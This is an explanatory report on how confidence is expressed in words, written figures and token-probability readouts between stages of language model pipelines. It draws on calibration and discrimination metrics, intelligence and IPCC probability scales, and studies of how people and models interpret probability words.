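# Verbal and Numeric Confidence in Language Model Pipelines

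## What does one model tell the next about how sure it is?

In a language model pipeline, the output of one model call becomes the input of another, with no person in between. Developers build pipelines for jobs that are hard to do in a single call, such as answering a question whose answer is spread across several documents. One model searches, another works out an intermediate answer, and another writes up the result. A handoff is the point where one stage passes its result to the next. The sending stage is upstream, and the receiving stage is downstream. Much of the literature calls each model in such a system an "agent" and the whole a "multi-agent system".

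Upstream results are sometimes wrong, so the next stage must choose whether to build on them or spend effort checking them. A statement of confidence, meaning how likely a result is to be right, could guide that choice. It may be a word ("probably"), a written figure ("70%") or a number that software computes from the model's internal probabilities. It helps only if it matches how often the sender is right and the next stage interprets it as intended.

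### One handoff in four forms

Suppose a user asks for a short report on the history of a factory. The first model searches an archive and returns a newspaper article that dates the opening to 1931 and a later company brochure that dates it to 1934. The second model is asked when the factory opened and answers 1931. The third model writes the report. It has a few searches left, which it could use to check the date or for something else.

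| Form of the handoff | What the third model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The factory opened in 1931." |
| Answer with a hedge | "The factory probably opened in 1931." |
| Answer with a percentage | "The factory opened in 1931. Confidence: 70%." |
| Answer with a readout | "The factory opened in 1931.", plus the value 0.70, which software computed from the second model's token probabilities |

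A model normally passes the next one only its answer, usually with some evidence. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe that most multi-agent systems give the downstream agent no quantitative signal of whether the answer is correct. They write the ordinary handoff as a triple (t, a, e) of subtask, answer and evidence, and add a fourth element c, a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that a is correct. Their retrieval pipeline resembles the factory example, except that one upstream agent both searches and answers. A planner first splits the question. The upstream agent then runs one search, answers its sub-question and copies out at most two supporting sentences. The downstream agent reads this report and may search twice more before answering the full question.

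Evidence gives the receiving model some basis for judging the answer. But an agent that quotes only the sentence supporting its answer would pass on the newspaper's 1931 and leave out the brochure, so the third model would not receive the rival date. The number c also covers only the year: 70% is the chance that the year is right, and the report as a whole may be more or less reliable than that.

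A hedge adds a word or two and can give a reason as well as a degree of confidence, as in "probably 1931, though a company brochure gives 1934". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, count this among the advantages of words over numbers. But hedges are imprecise and depend on context, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, and speakers do not agree on what they mean.

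A model produces a confidence percentage the same way it produces any other text, even though the figure looks like a measurement. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, explains that after the word "Confidence:", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a token is the unit of text a model generates), including those for the numbers 0 to 100. One of these tokens becomes the output. If the second model put 40% of its probability on "70" and 35% on "90", the third model would receive only one figure. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, add that this sampling makes the figure vary from run to run, and that in practice the figures take only a handful of distinct values.

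A readout skips the sampling and uses the probabilities themselves. The simplest recipe, which *UMAS* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in multi-agent systems, takes as its starting point, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

Here x is the input, y the answer, and yₜ its t-th token. If the model writes "1931" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's score is their product, 0.72. Long answers score low just because they have more tokens, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.85 here. Both scores measure how probable the wording is, which is only a proxy for how probable the claim is.

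The readout of Fan and colleagues aims at the claim more directly. The model first writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, and then reaches a point where it has to produce one of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. Software takes the raw scores (logits) z_H and z_L of the two tokens and converts their difference into a probability:

c = σ(z_H − z_L), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

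Equal scores give 0.5. A difference of about 0.85 gives the 0.70 of the example.

A model's readout can change greatly with the text that precedes the answer. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they read off the token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. This counts against treating the readout as the model's real confidence and the written figure as a more or less accurate report of it. A readout therefore means little unless one knows how it was taken.

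Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that don't provide token probabilities. A pipeline built on such a model can pass along confidence expressed in words or written numbers, but not a readout of the token probabilities.

### What "verbalized confidence" means

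Papers use "verbalized confidence" in different senses, so a finding about it is often not a finding about hedges. Most machine-learning papers use the term for anything the model writes out, including figures. When Kim and Kang compare verbalized with token confidence, the verbalized score is a written probability between 0.0 and 1.0. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) counts both "61%" and "highly likely" as verbalized uncertainty. Wang and Zhang do the same but then distinguish numeric from linguistic verbalization. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), however, reserves "verbalized" for words such as "possibly" and "certainly" and uses "numerical" for statements such as "I'm 75% confident".

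From here on, *verbal confidence* means confidence expressed in words, and *numeric confidence* means a probability or score that the model writes as text. *Readout confidence* means a probability that software computes from the model's token probabilities. A *hedge* is any wording that weakens a claim, whether or not it names a degree of likelihood.

### Where the signal can fail

In the factory example, the report may end up with a misplaced certainty about 1931 for quite different reasons.

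The sender's confidence may be wrong. The second model writes "90%" on answers of this kind but is right only 70% of the time. The third model interprets the figure correctly and reasonably leaves the date unchecked.

The receiver may also read the signal differently than the sender meant it. For example, the second model might use "probably" when it is right 70% of the time, while the third treats the word as near-certain. Prior beliefs can widen this gap. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models turned probability words into numbers much as people do, but their prior beliefs about the statement distorted the results. A third model that strongly favored 1934 might then take "probably 1931" as weaker than "probably" attached to a date it had no view on.

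The signal may also be lost between stages. The second stage's output format may have a field for the year but none for confidence, or the third model may shorten "probably opened in 1931" to "opened in 1931" because the sentence reads better. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary interfaces pass on an upstream stage's decision but not how close it was. The lost doubt still matters, since, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes, an agent that accepts a confident claim inherits the uncertainty behind it.

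These faults need different fixes, and the final output alone rarely shows which one occurred. If a sender overstates its confidence by twenty points and a receiver discounts every figure by twenty points, the two errors cancel until someone replaces one of the models.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Researchers have precise measures for the sender's side. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Formally, with c for the confidence and p for any value it can take,

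P(answer is right | c = p) = p

A model should be right on 70% of the answers it marks as 70% confident. Fan and colleagues argue that this matters more in a pipeline than in a chat with a person, because another agent uses the number automatically, so a systematic error in the number becomes a systematic error in what that agent does. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen.

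The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the second model answers ten sub-questions and gets seven right. If it states 0.9 every time, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If it states 0.7 every time, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Stating 0.7 is also perfectly calibrated, since the model gets 70% of the answers right.

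It is useless, however, for deciding which answer to check. Every answer carries the same number, so the third model knows that about three of the ten are wrong and has no idea which. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* with a model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. What such a model lacks is *discrimination*, the capacity of the confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

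AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence in a right answer and c⁻ the confidence in a wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. With a constant figure all 21 are ties, and the AUROC is 0.5, the value for pure chance. Perfect separation gives 1.

Two more ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers show how the measures can differ. In the first, the model states 1.0 for five answers, all of them right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right. In the second, it halves those figures to 0.5 and 0.2.

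| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 on five, 0.4 on five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 on five, 0.2 on five | 0.35 | 0.265 | 0.86 |

A downstream stage that can recheck only five answers would pick the five marked 0.4 in the third row and catch all three errors. If every answer were marked 0.7, it would have to pick at random and would catch 1.5 errors on average. The last row ranks the answers as well as the third, so its AUROC is the same, but a receiver with a fixed rule such as "search again below 0.6" would recheck all ten. The Brier score reflects both poor separation and miscalibration. Lin and colleagues give the standard decomposition: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall share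 of right answers (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). This gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 for a constant 0.9 and 0 − 0.09 + 0.21 for the third row.

An AUROC of 0.86 would be a good result in practice. Yona and colleagues reviewed published values for factual question answering and found most between 0.70 and 0.85, though several of the underlying studies used older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. They also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the figure was still about 28%.

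To apply formulas like the Brier score to a hedge such as "probably", someone must first assign it a number. Wang and Zhang list the usual ways to do this: values from human annotators, a mapping fitted to a small set of answers with known outcomes, or a second model that judges the phrase in context. A poor score for verbal confidence may therefore reflect how the hedge was converted to a number as much as the hedging itself.

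### Faithfulness

Calibration compares confidence with the world. *Faithfulness* compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. In the 2024 paper that introduced the measure, Yona and colleagues define it for a response R that makes a set of assertions A₁ … Aₙ:

faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Decisiveness, dec, is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion from the response alone, as estimated by a judge model. Internal confidence, conf, is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict the original when the model is asked the same question again, 20 times in the experiments. Suppose the second model writes "The factory probably opened in 1931", and the judge estimates its decisiveness at 0.7. If ten of the 20 new answers give another year, internal confidence is 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.8.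 "The factory opened in 1931", with a decisiveness of 1, would have a faithfulness of 0.5.

A faithful model can still be wrong. If all 20 repeats say 1931 and the factory opened in 1934, a flat assertion of 1931 still scores as fully faithful. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes faithfulness attainable, because it requires the model to match its own internal state, which is available in principle, while the facts may not be. They also stress that faithfulness applies to each answer separately, whereas calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Faithfulness is less useful to the third model in the factory example, which has to determine whether 1931 is right. A faithful sender helps it only to the extent that the sender's internal confidence tracks whether its answers are correct.

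Another weakness of the definition is that decisiveness depends on the judgement of a reader who stands in for a person, whereas the next reader in a pipeline is a model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore test a looser standard. A model might use "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly" and still be informative, provided that it always uses "perhaps" at the same level of internal confidence. They average the model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it uses a given expression, and ask whether that average is the same across tasks. If it is, a downstream stage could learn what the model means by each expression, even if no human speaker uses it that way.

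## How do people read probability words and probability numbers?

Researchers who score a model's hedges often assign them numerical values from studies of human readers. Those studies find fairly stable averages for most probability words, but individual readers differ widely, and the same reader may interpret a word differently when the subject changes. Numbers avoid some of these problems but have a few of their own.

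### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed to the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members and found that each had a somewhat different figure in mind. The lowest was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

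The Board members' answers to Kent were perhaps more troubling than the chairman's surprise. The members had worked through the text together and agreed on a phrase, but not on the probability it expressed. If each had written down a percentage, they would have seen the disagreement before the estimate went out.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of phrases and odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but soon dropped this version because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would have picked them up from the words. The next version started from the numbers and had only five steps between impossibility and certainty, each with a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

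Some colleagues pinned the chart to their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called those who objected on principle "poets". One of them replied that Kent was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. People also kept introducing synonyms. As Kent remembered it, "we believe" came from General Smith, who presided over the committee that approved the estimates, and nobody was in a position to tell him it was not allowed. Kent eventually gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

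### Official scales

The current US rule nevertheless looks much like Kent's table. It is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI has since amended the directive and still lists it in *Intelligence Community Directives*. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two parallel sets of seven terms. For example, "likely" and "probable" both mean 55–80%. A text that mixes the two sets must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

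*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a separate scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports have many authors in different disciplines. The table compares the main terms. Kent's ranges come from adding and subtracting his margins.

| Degree of likelihood | Kent | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
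|---|---|---|---|
| Close to certain | "almost certain", 87–99% | "almost certain", 95–99% | "virtually certain", 99–100% |
| Very likely | no separate step | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | "probable", 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | "probably not", 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | no separate step | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Close to impossible | "almost certainly not", 2–12% | "almost no chance", 1–5% | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |

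US intelligence reports and IPCC climate reports define the same probability words differently. A 60% probability is "likely" on the US intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale, while 85% is "very likely" on the first and "likely" on the second. Software that converts each word to the midpoint of its range would convert "likely" to 67.5% on the US scale and 83% on the IPCC scale.

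Part of the difference comes from two ideas of what a probability word means. The US ranges lie end to end, so apart from the shared endpoints each probability has one term. The IPCC's "likely", by contrast, is a threshold. It covers everything from 66% up, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a family of theories in semantics that treat probability words in general this way. Each word w has a threshold θ, and

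"E is w" is true when P(E) > θ

On this view, it is true to call a near-certainty "likely". But a reader who expects writers to be as informative as they can will take the word to mean less than 90%, because the writer did not choose "very likely". Anyone designing a rule to convert words into numbers therefore has to choose between the literal meaning and the narrower one that readers usually infer.

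Both standards also separate likelihood from *confidence*, a term they use more narrowly than this report does. Likelihood is the chance that an event happens, and confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is. A fair coin and a question with no evidence may both get 50%, but only the coin's figure has a solid basis. ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They rate confidence on a separate five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high", and readers should not interpret these levels as probabilities.

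In The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the directive's probability scale. The analyst blames the scale's precision and proposes four categories instead of seven. The analyst overstates the problem by saying that the scale requires judging probabilities in steps of five percentage points, since five of the seven ranges are between 10 and 25 points wide. But the same difficulty with precision led Kent and Foster to go from eleven phrases to five.

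### What readers take the words to mean

David Wark, who consulted Kent about the problem, surveyed readers and writers of intelligence reports for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who answered gave each of 41 expressions a chance out of 100 or marked it as having no numerical meaning. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers lay within ten points of the most common one, and 16 expressions met that standard. "Probably" met it easily, with 90% of analysts within ten points of their most common answer, 75, and 86% of policy officers within ten points of theirs, 70. "Serious possibility" did not meet it. The analysts' answers had two peaks, and fewer than half lay within ten points of the most common value. On Wark's graph, most of the answers ranged from 25 to 95.

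The policy officers also tended to assign lower probabilities to the words than the analysts did. Analysts most often read "highly likely" as 90 percent, while policy officers most often read it as 80 percent. The gap is modest, but the analysts wrote the estimates and the policy officers acted on them. The survey was informal, and Wark acknowledged that supervisors' attitudes or office discussions could have influenced the answers.

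In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) gathered average values for 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite differences in the people, the questions and the context. They thought the averages were stable enough to make a standard vocabulary worth trying. They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

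Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. The averages rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. Vogel and colleagues conclude that there is a common vocabulary across studies, but for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Even the average for "impossible" varies between meta-analyses, from 7% in this one to 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's. Much of the evidence comes from students reading words in a neutral context, and only one of the 21 studies asked patients.

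People can misunderstand each other's probability words even when the averages are stable, because individuals differ from the average. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz collected values for "likely" that ranged from 50% to 95%, depending on the person. Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that each individual uses the words consistently, and that people agree much better on their order than on their values. For instance, British, Greek and Malaysian samples ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them considerably different numbers. A receiver who knows how a particular sender uses the words can therefore recover much of the meaning. Without that knowledge, the receiver can still rank the sender's claims by likelihood, but can't safely apply a rule such as "check everything below 60%". In the terms used for models, differences in how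 people use the words can ruin calibration while preserving discrimination. Most people also seem unaware that others read these words differently, so they have little reason to ask what a sender means by them.

Reagan and colleagues found that positive expressions such as "likely" usually lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* calculates that the average human values for "likely" and "unlikely" in Mosteller and Youtz's data add up to 85%, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100%. Switching between positive and negative wording can therefore change the message. If "likely" means L%, then "unlikely" means (85 − L)%. A reader told that a date is "likely to be right" gives it a probability of L%, but a reader told that it is "unlikely to be wrong" should, by subtraction, give it 100 − (85 − L) = L + 15%, which is 15 points higher. Negative words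 are also less precise. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, confirmed this in a larger sample of the general population, whose readings of negative terms also agreed less well with official guidelines.

An organization could base its scale on how readers already interpret probability words instead of on a committee's definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this for climate reports in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They assigned numerical ranges to phrases to maximize agreement between communicators, and the resulting scale proved more effective than the IPCC's own. Such a scale is easier for readers, who may never have seen the official table. Printing the range next to the word, as in "likely (66–100%)", helps even more because readers don't have to look up or remember what the word means.

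### Why "possible" is the least stable word

Mosteller and Youtz found broad agreement on what probability words mean, but "possible" was the clear exception, with different meanings for different people. Kent had already described two of these. In one usage, "possible" means only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, so it is possible that any horse in a race will win, however poor its chances. In the other, it is the lowest term in the series "certain, probable, possible" and stands for a low probability, perhaps anything under 20, 30 or 40%. Writers then add adjectives to convey a higher probability, which is how the Board came to write "serious possibility".

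Kent preferred to keep "possible" for the broad sense, to signal that something matters but that the evidence does not support any odds. Under the resulting rule, "possible" must never take a modifier. This is a problem for a receiver that needs a number, because "possible" in this sense cannot be correctly translated into one.

Readers asked for a number have to give one even if they think the word covers a wide range. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that human answers cluster near zero and near 50%, with an average of about 37%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives an average of 42% and a range from 17% to 89%. In Wark's survey, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50, but only 53% of the analysts came within ten points of it. The survey method may also have added to the peak at 50. When respondents marked several values, Wark recorded the mean, so somebody who thought "possible"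 covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded the same way as somebody who answered 50.

### How the event changes the word

The number people assign to a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports a 1986 study by Wallsten and colleagues in which people gave the same expressions higher values when the event was common than when it was rare. Readers seem to mix the event's *base rate*, its frequency before any specific evidence comes in, into the meaning of the word.

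People who adjust their reading of a probability word for how common the event is can count that information twice. Suppose a forecaster knows that snow is rare in October, takes this into account, and concludes from the latest data that snow is "likely" tomorrow, meaning 70%. A listener who thinks "but it rarely snows in October" and reads the word as 50% has adjusted for the season a second time. If the forecaster says "70%" instead, the listener may still doubt the forecast, but knows what the forecaster concluded and can keep that separate from the doubt.

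People also read the same probability word as more likely when the outcome is worse, even when base rates are held constant. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people soften bad news out of politeness, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor means something stronger. People also hedge more when speaking to a manager, teacher or parent, and hedging limits the damage to their reputation if they turn out to be wrong. Listeners therefore have to judge how much a word like "might" reflects doubt rather than tact.

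The IPCC mentions the effect of severity in its guidance. It prefers to give a probability range without a probability word, such as 90–95%, when it has enough information to do so.

### Arithmetic with words

A conclusion often depends on several uncertain steps, and here the difference between words and figures is largest. Suppose a claim A is likely, and a second claim B is likely if A is true. The probability that both are true is

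P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If one event is likely, and a second is likely given the first, the chance of both can be less than even. With 70% for each, it is 49%. The words alone don't show this drop, so a reader who sees only "likely" twice may well call the combined outcome "likely" too.

Official definitions make it possible to combine probability words across several steps, but the result quickly becomes vague. On the US scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%, so two likely steps give a combined probability of 30% to 64%. Three give 17% to 51%, which stretches from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance". In general, n steps give a range from 0.55ⁿ to 0.80ⁿ, and the upper end is about 1.45ⁿ times the lower. After five steps, the range is 5% to 33%. The range is wider still with the IPCC's "likely", for which three steps give 29% to 100%.

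If three sources independently judge the same claim "likely" on the US scale, the average of their probabilities must also lie between 55% and 80%, so the word still fits. Words are therefore less of a handicap in pooling opinions on one question than in following a chain of dependent claims, and pipelines often follow such chains. Exact figures make it possible to multiply the probabilities in a chain, but they don't make the inputs accurate, and a product of five overconfident percentages will also be overconfident.

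Mastrandrea and colleagues advise human authors to consider evaluating the certainty of the cause and the effect separately when one finding depends on another. A climate report might say that an effect is very likely if warming reaches a given level, and give the probability of that warming elsewhere. The reader then knows which part is uncertain and can update that part without changing the other.

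### The case for words

People still have good reasons to use probability words. Speakers rarely have a precise probability to report, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes imprecise wording as an advantage on subjects where no precise probability is available. Someone who thinks that a date is probably right may have no basis for choosing between 65% and 80%, so writing "73%" would add information that they do not have.

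Several studies found that speakers prefer to give probabilities in words, while listeners prefer to receive them as numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite one in which physicians preferred words and their patients preferred numbers. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites newer work in medicine and intelligence analysis in which speakers also tended to prefer numbers, more strongly when the consequences were serious.

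Rounding answers part of the objection about false precision. People treat multiples of five as round numbers and usually understand them as approximate, so "70%" implies less precision than "72%". A range such as "60–80%" can express vague evidence more openly, because it shows how vague the speaker is being, which "probably" does not. Ranges can describe a quantity as well as its probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) distinguishes a probability attached to a particular outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain, from a range of amounts, such as 1–4 mm of rain. In the factory example, "between 1931 and 1934" may be nearly certain where "1931" is only probable, and the wider statement would be enough for many reports.

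Another argument for words is that they point the reader toward one outcome. "There is some chance that the date is wrong" and "It is unlikely that the date is wrong" can both describe a 20% chance, but a reader is more likely to check the date after reading the first. This is useful to a doctor who knows what the patient should do next. It is a drawback when the sender does not know what the receiver will use the date for, because the choice of phrase may push the decision in a direction the evidence does not support.

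Numbers can also frame an outcome positively or negatively, because someone has to choose which event they describe. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people take a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, and advise authors to consider giving both. Numbers can also mislead readers who are not comfortable with them. Both problems are smaller than the gap between 20% and 80% that Kent found within a single committee.

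### When the writer is a language model

People bring the same habits to a model's answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that users systematically overestimate how accurate a model's responses are. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers who cannot check the content apparently take length as a sign of quality. The surrounding text can therefore undermine either a probability word or a percentage, though the finding does not show which would have served these users better.

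Chatbots often answer without a hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Newer models may well do better, but the test illustrates why readers should not take a missing hedge as a sign of certainty.

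When people talk to each other, experience eventually corrects some of this. Confident speakers persuade at first, but if they turn out to be wrong, they lose more credibility than speakers who hedged. Listeners also judge a speaker's motives and reliability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that these defenses work less well with a model because users can assess only its response, not the reasoning or intention behind it. Users may even make the wrong corrections. For example, a patient who allows for tact when a doctor says "possible" may do the same with a chatbot, even though tact may have had nothing to do with its choice of word.

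One remedy is to make models use hedges the way people read them. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned the averages from Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis into a table for choosing a model's words. A confidence above 40% and up to 55% becomes "possible", one above 55% and up to 70% becomes "likely", and one above 90% becomes "certain". The table makes the model's vocabulary consistent, but it keeps the weaknesses of the averages. It gives "possible" a narrow range around the middle, for example, although many people use the word for much lower probabilities. The top step is also risky, because Eikema and colleagues measure confidence from repeated answers, as Yona and colleagues do, so an answer that 8% of the repeats contradict would still count as "certain". The US directive's scale stops at "almost certain".

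## Do language models agree with people, and with each other, on what probability words mean?

Current language models generally rank the common probability words in the same order as people do, and most give them values near the human averages. But a model's reading of a word also depends on whether the model itself rates the attached claim as true. Nearly every experiment tests one model at a time rather than a handoff between two.

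Language models have been able to interpret probability words for only a few years. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models of the time. Each model was given a scene and two versions of a conclusion, one with a fitting probability word and one with a word at least 40 percentage points off. GPT-2 preferred the fitting word 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored about 90%. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared larger models with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 matched the survey on expressions such as "almost certain" and "about even", but differed from it on 12 of 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5 differed on 11. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 points away from the human median.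 Newer models have mostly come closer to people's estimates, although the studies use different human benchmarks.

### Reading a word without an opinion on the claim

*Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023) treats communication by probability words as a game for two players. The first player receives a number, say 63%, and picks a phrase for it. The second sees only the phrase and guesses the number, so a guess of 70% would be off by seven points. The experiment tested only the second player's part. GPT-4 and 25 people put numbers on 23 phrases in sentences about medicine or investment, and GPT-4's answers were closer to the group's than the median person's were. Its answer was still far from the group's on one phrase in each setting, "low risk" for investments and "not certain" in medicine.

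In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) built a larger human baseline. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The participants knew nothing about Maria's boss, so they could judge only from the word "likely". The researchers combined 60 such statements with 14 expressions to get a distribution of answers for each expression, in steps of five points.

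They then scored each answer by the share of people who had chosen the same number. Individual people scored 17.6% on average. Seven of the ten models did significantly better, and the best, Gemini, reached 25.4%. The highest possible score was 27.6%, which comes from always giving the most common human answer. Gemini's average answer for an expression differed from the human average by about four points. The two weakest models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, differed by more than 20 points, which is not much better than answering at random.

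Models score well on this measure partly because their answers vary little. People's answers range widely, while a model tends to repeat a few typical values, so it can agree with people as a group better than most individuals do. This helps a receiver interpret a sender who uses probability words in the average way, but not one who uses "likely" to mean 55%.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, from August 2026, covers 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and small open models. The researchers gave each model eleven expressions in isolation, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the results with the averages for people in Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. "Possible" showed the largest gap, with an average of about 51 for models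 against 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most on this word, as people do.

The models also gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words. The size of the shift follows from the study's sums for pairs of opposite words.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "impossible" and "certain" | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
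| "improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

Replacing "likely to be right" with "unlikely to be wrong" raises the implied probability of being right by about four points for the average model, compared with 15 for people. A stage that rephrases a hedge this way therefore distorts the stated confidence less when the next reader is a model. However, individual models differ a good deal. The sum of the probabilities they assign to "unlikely" and "likely" has a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the 19 models.

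The shift may be larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. The average difference was 2.1 points (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.067 in another), and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

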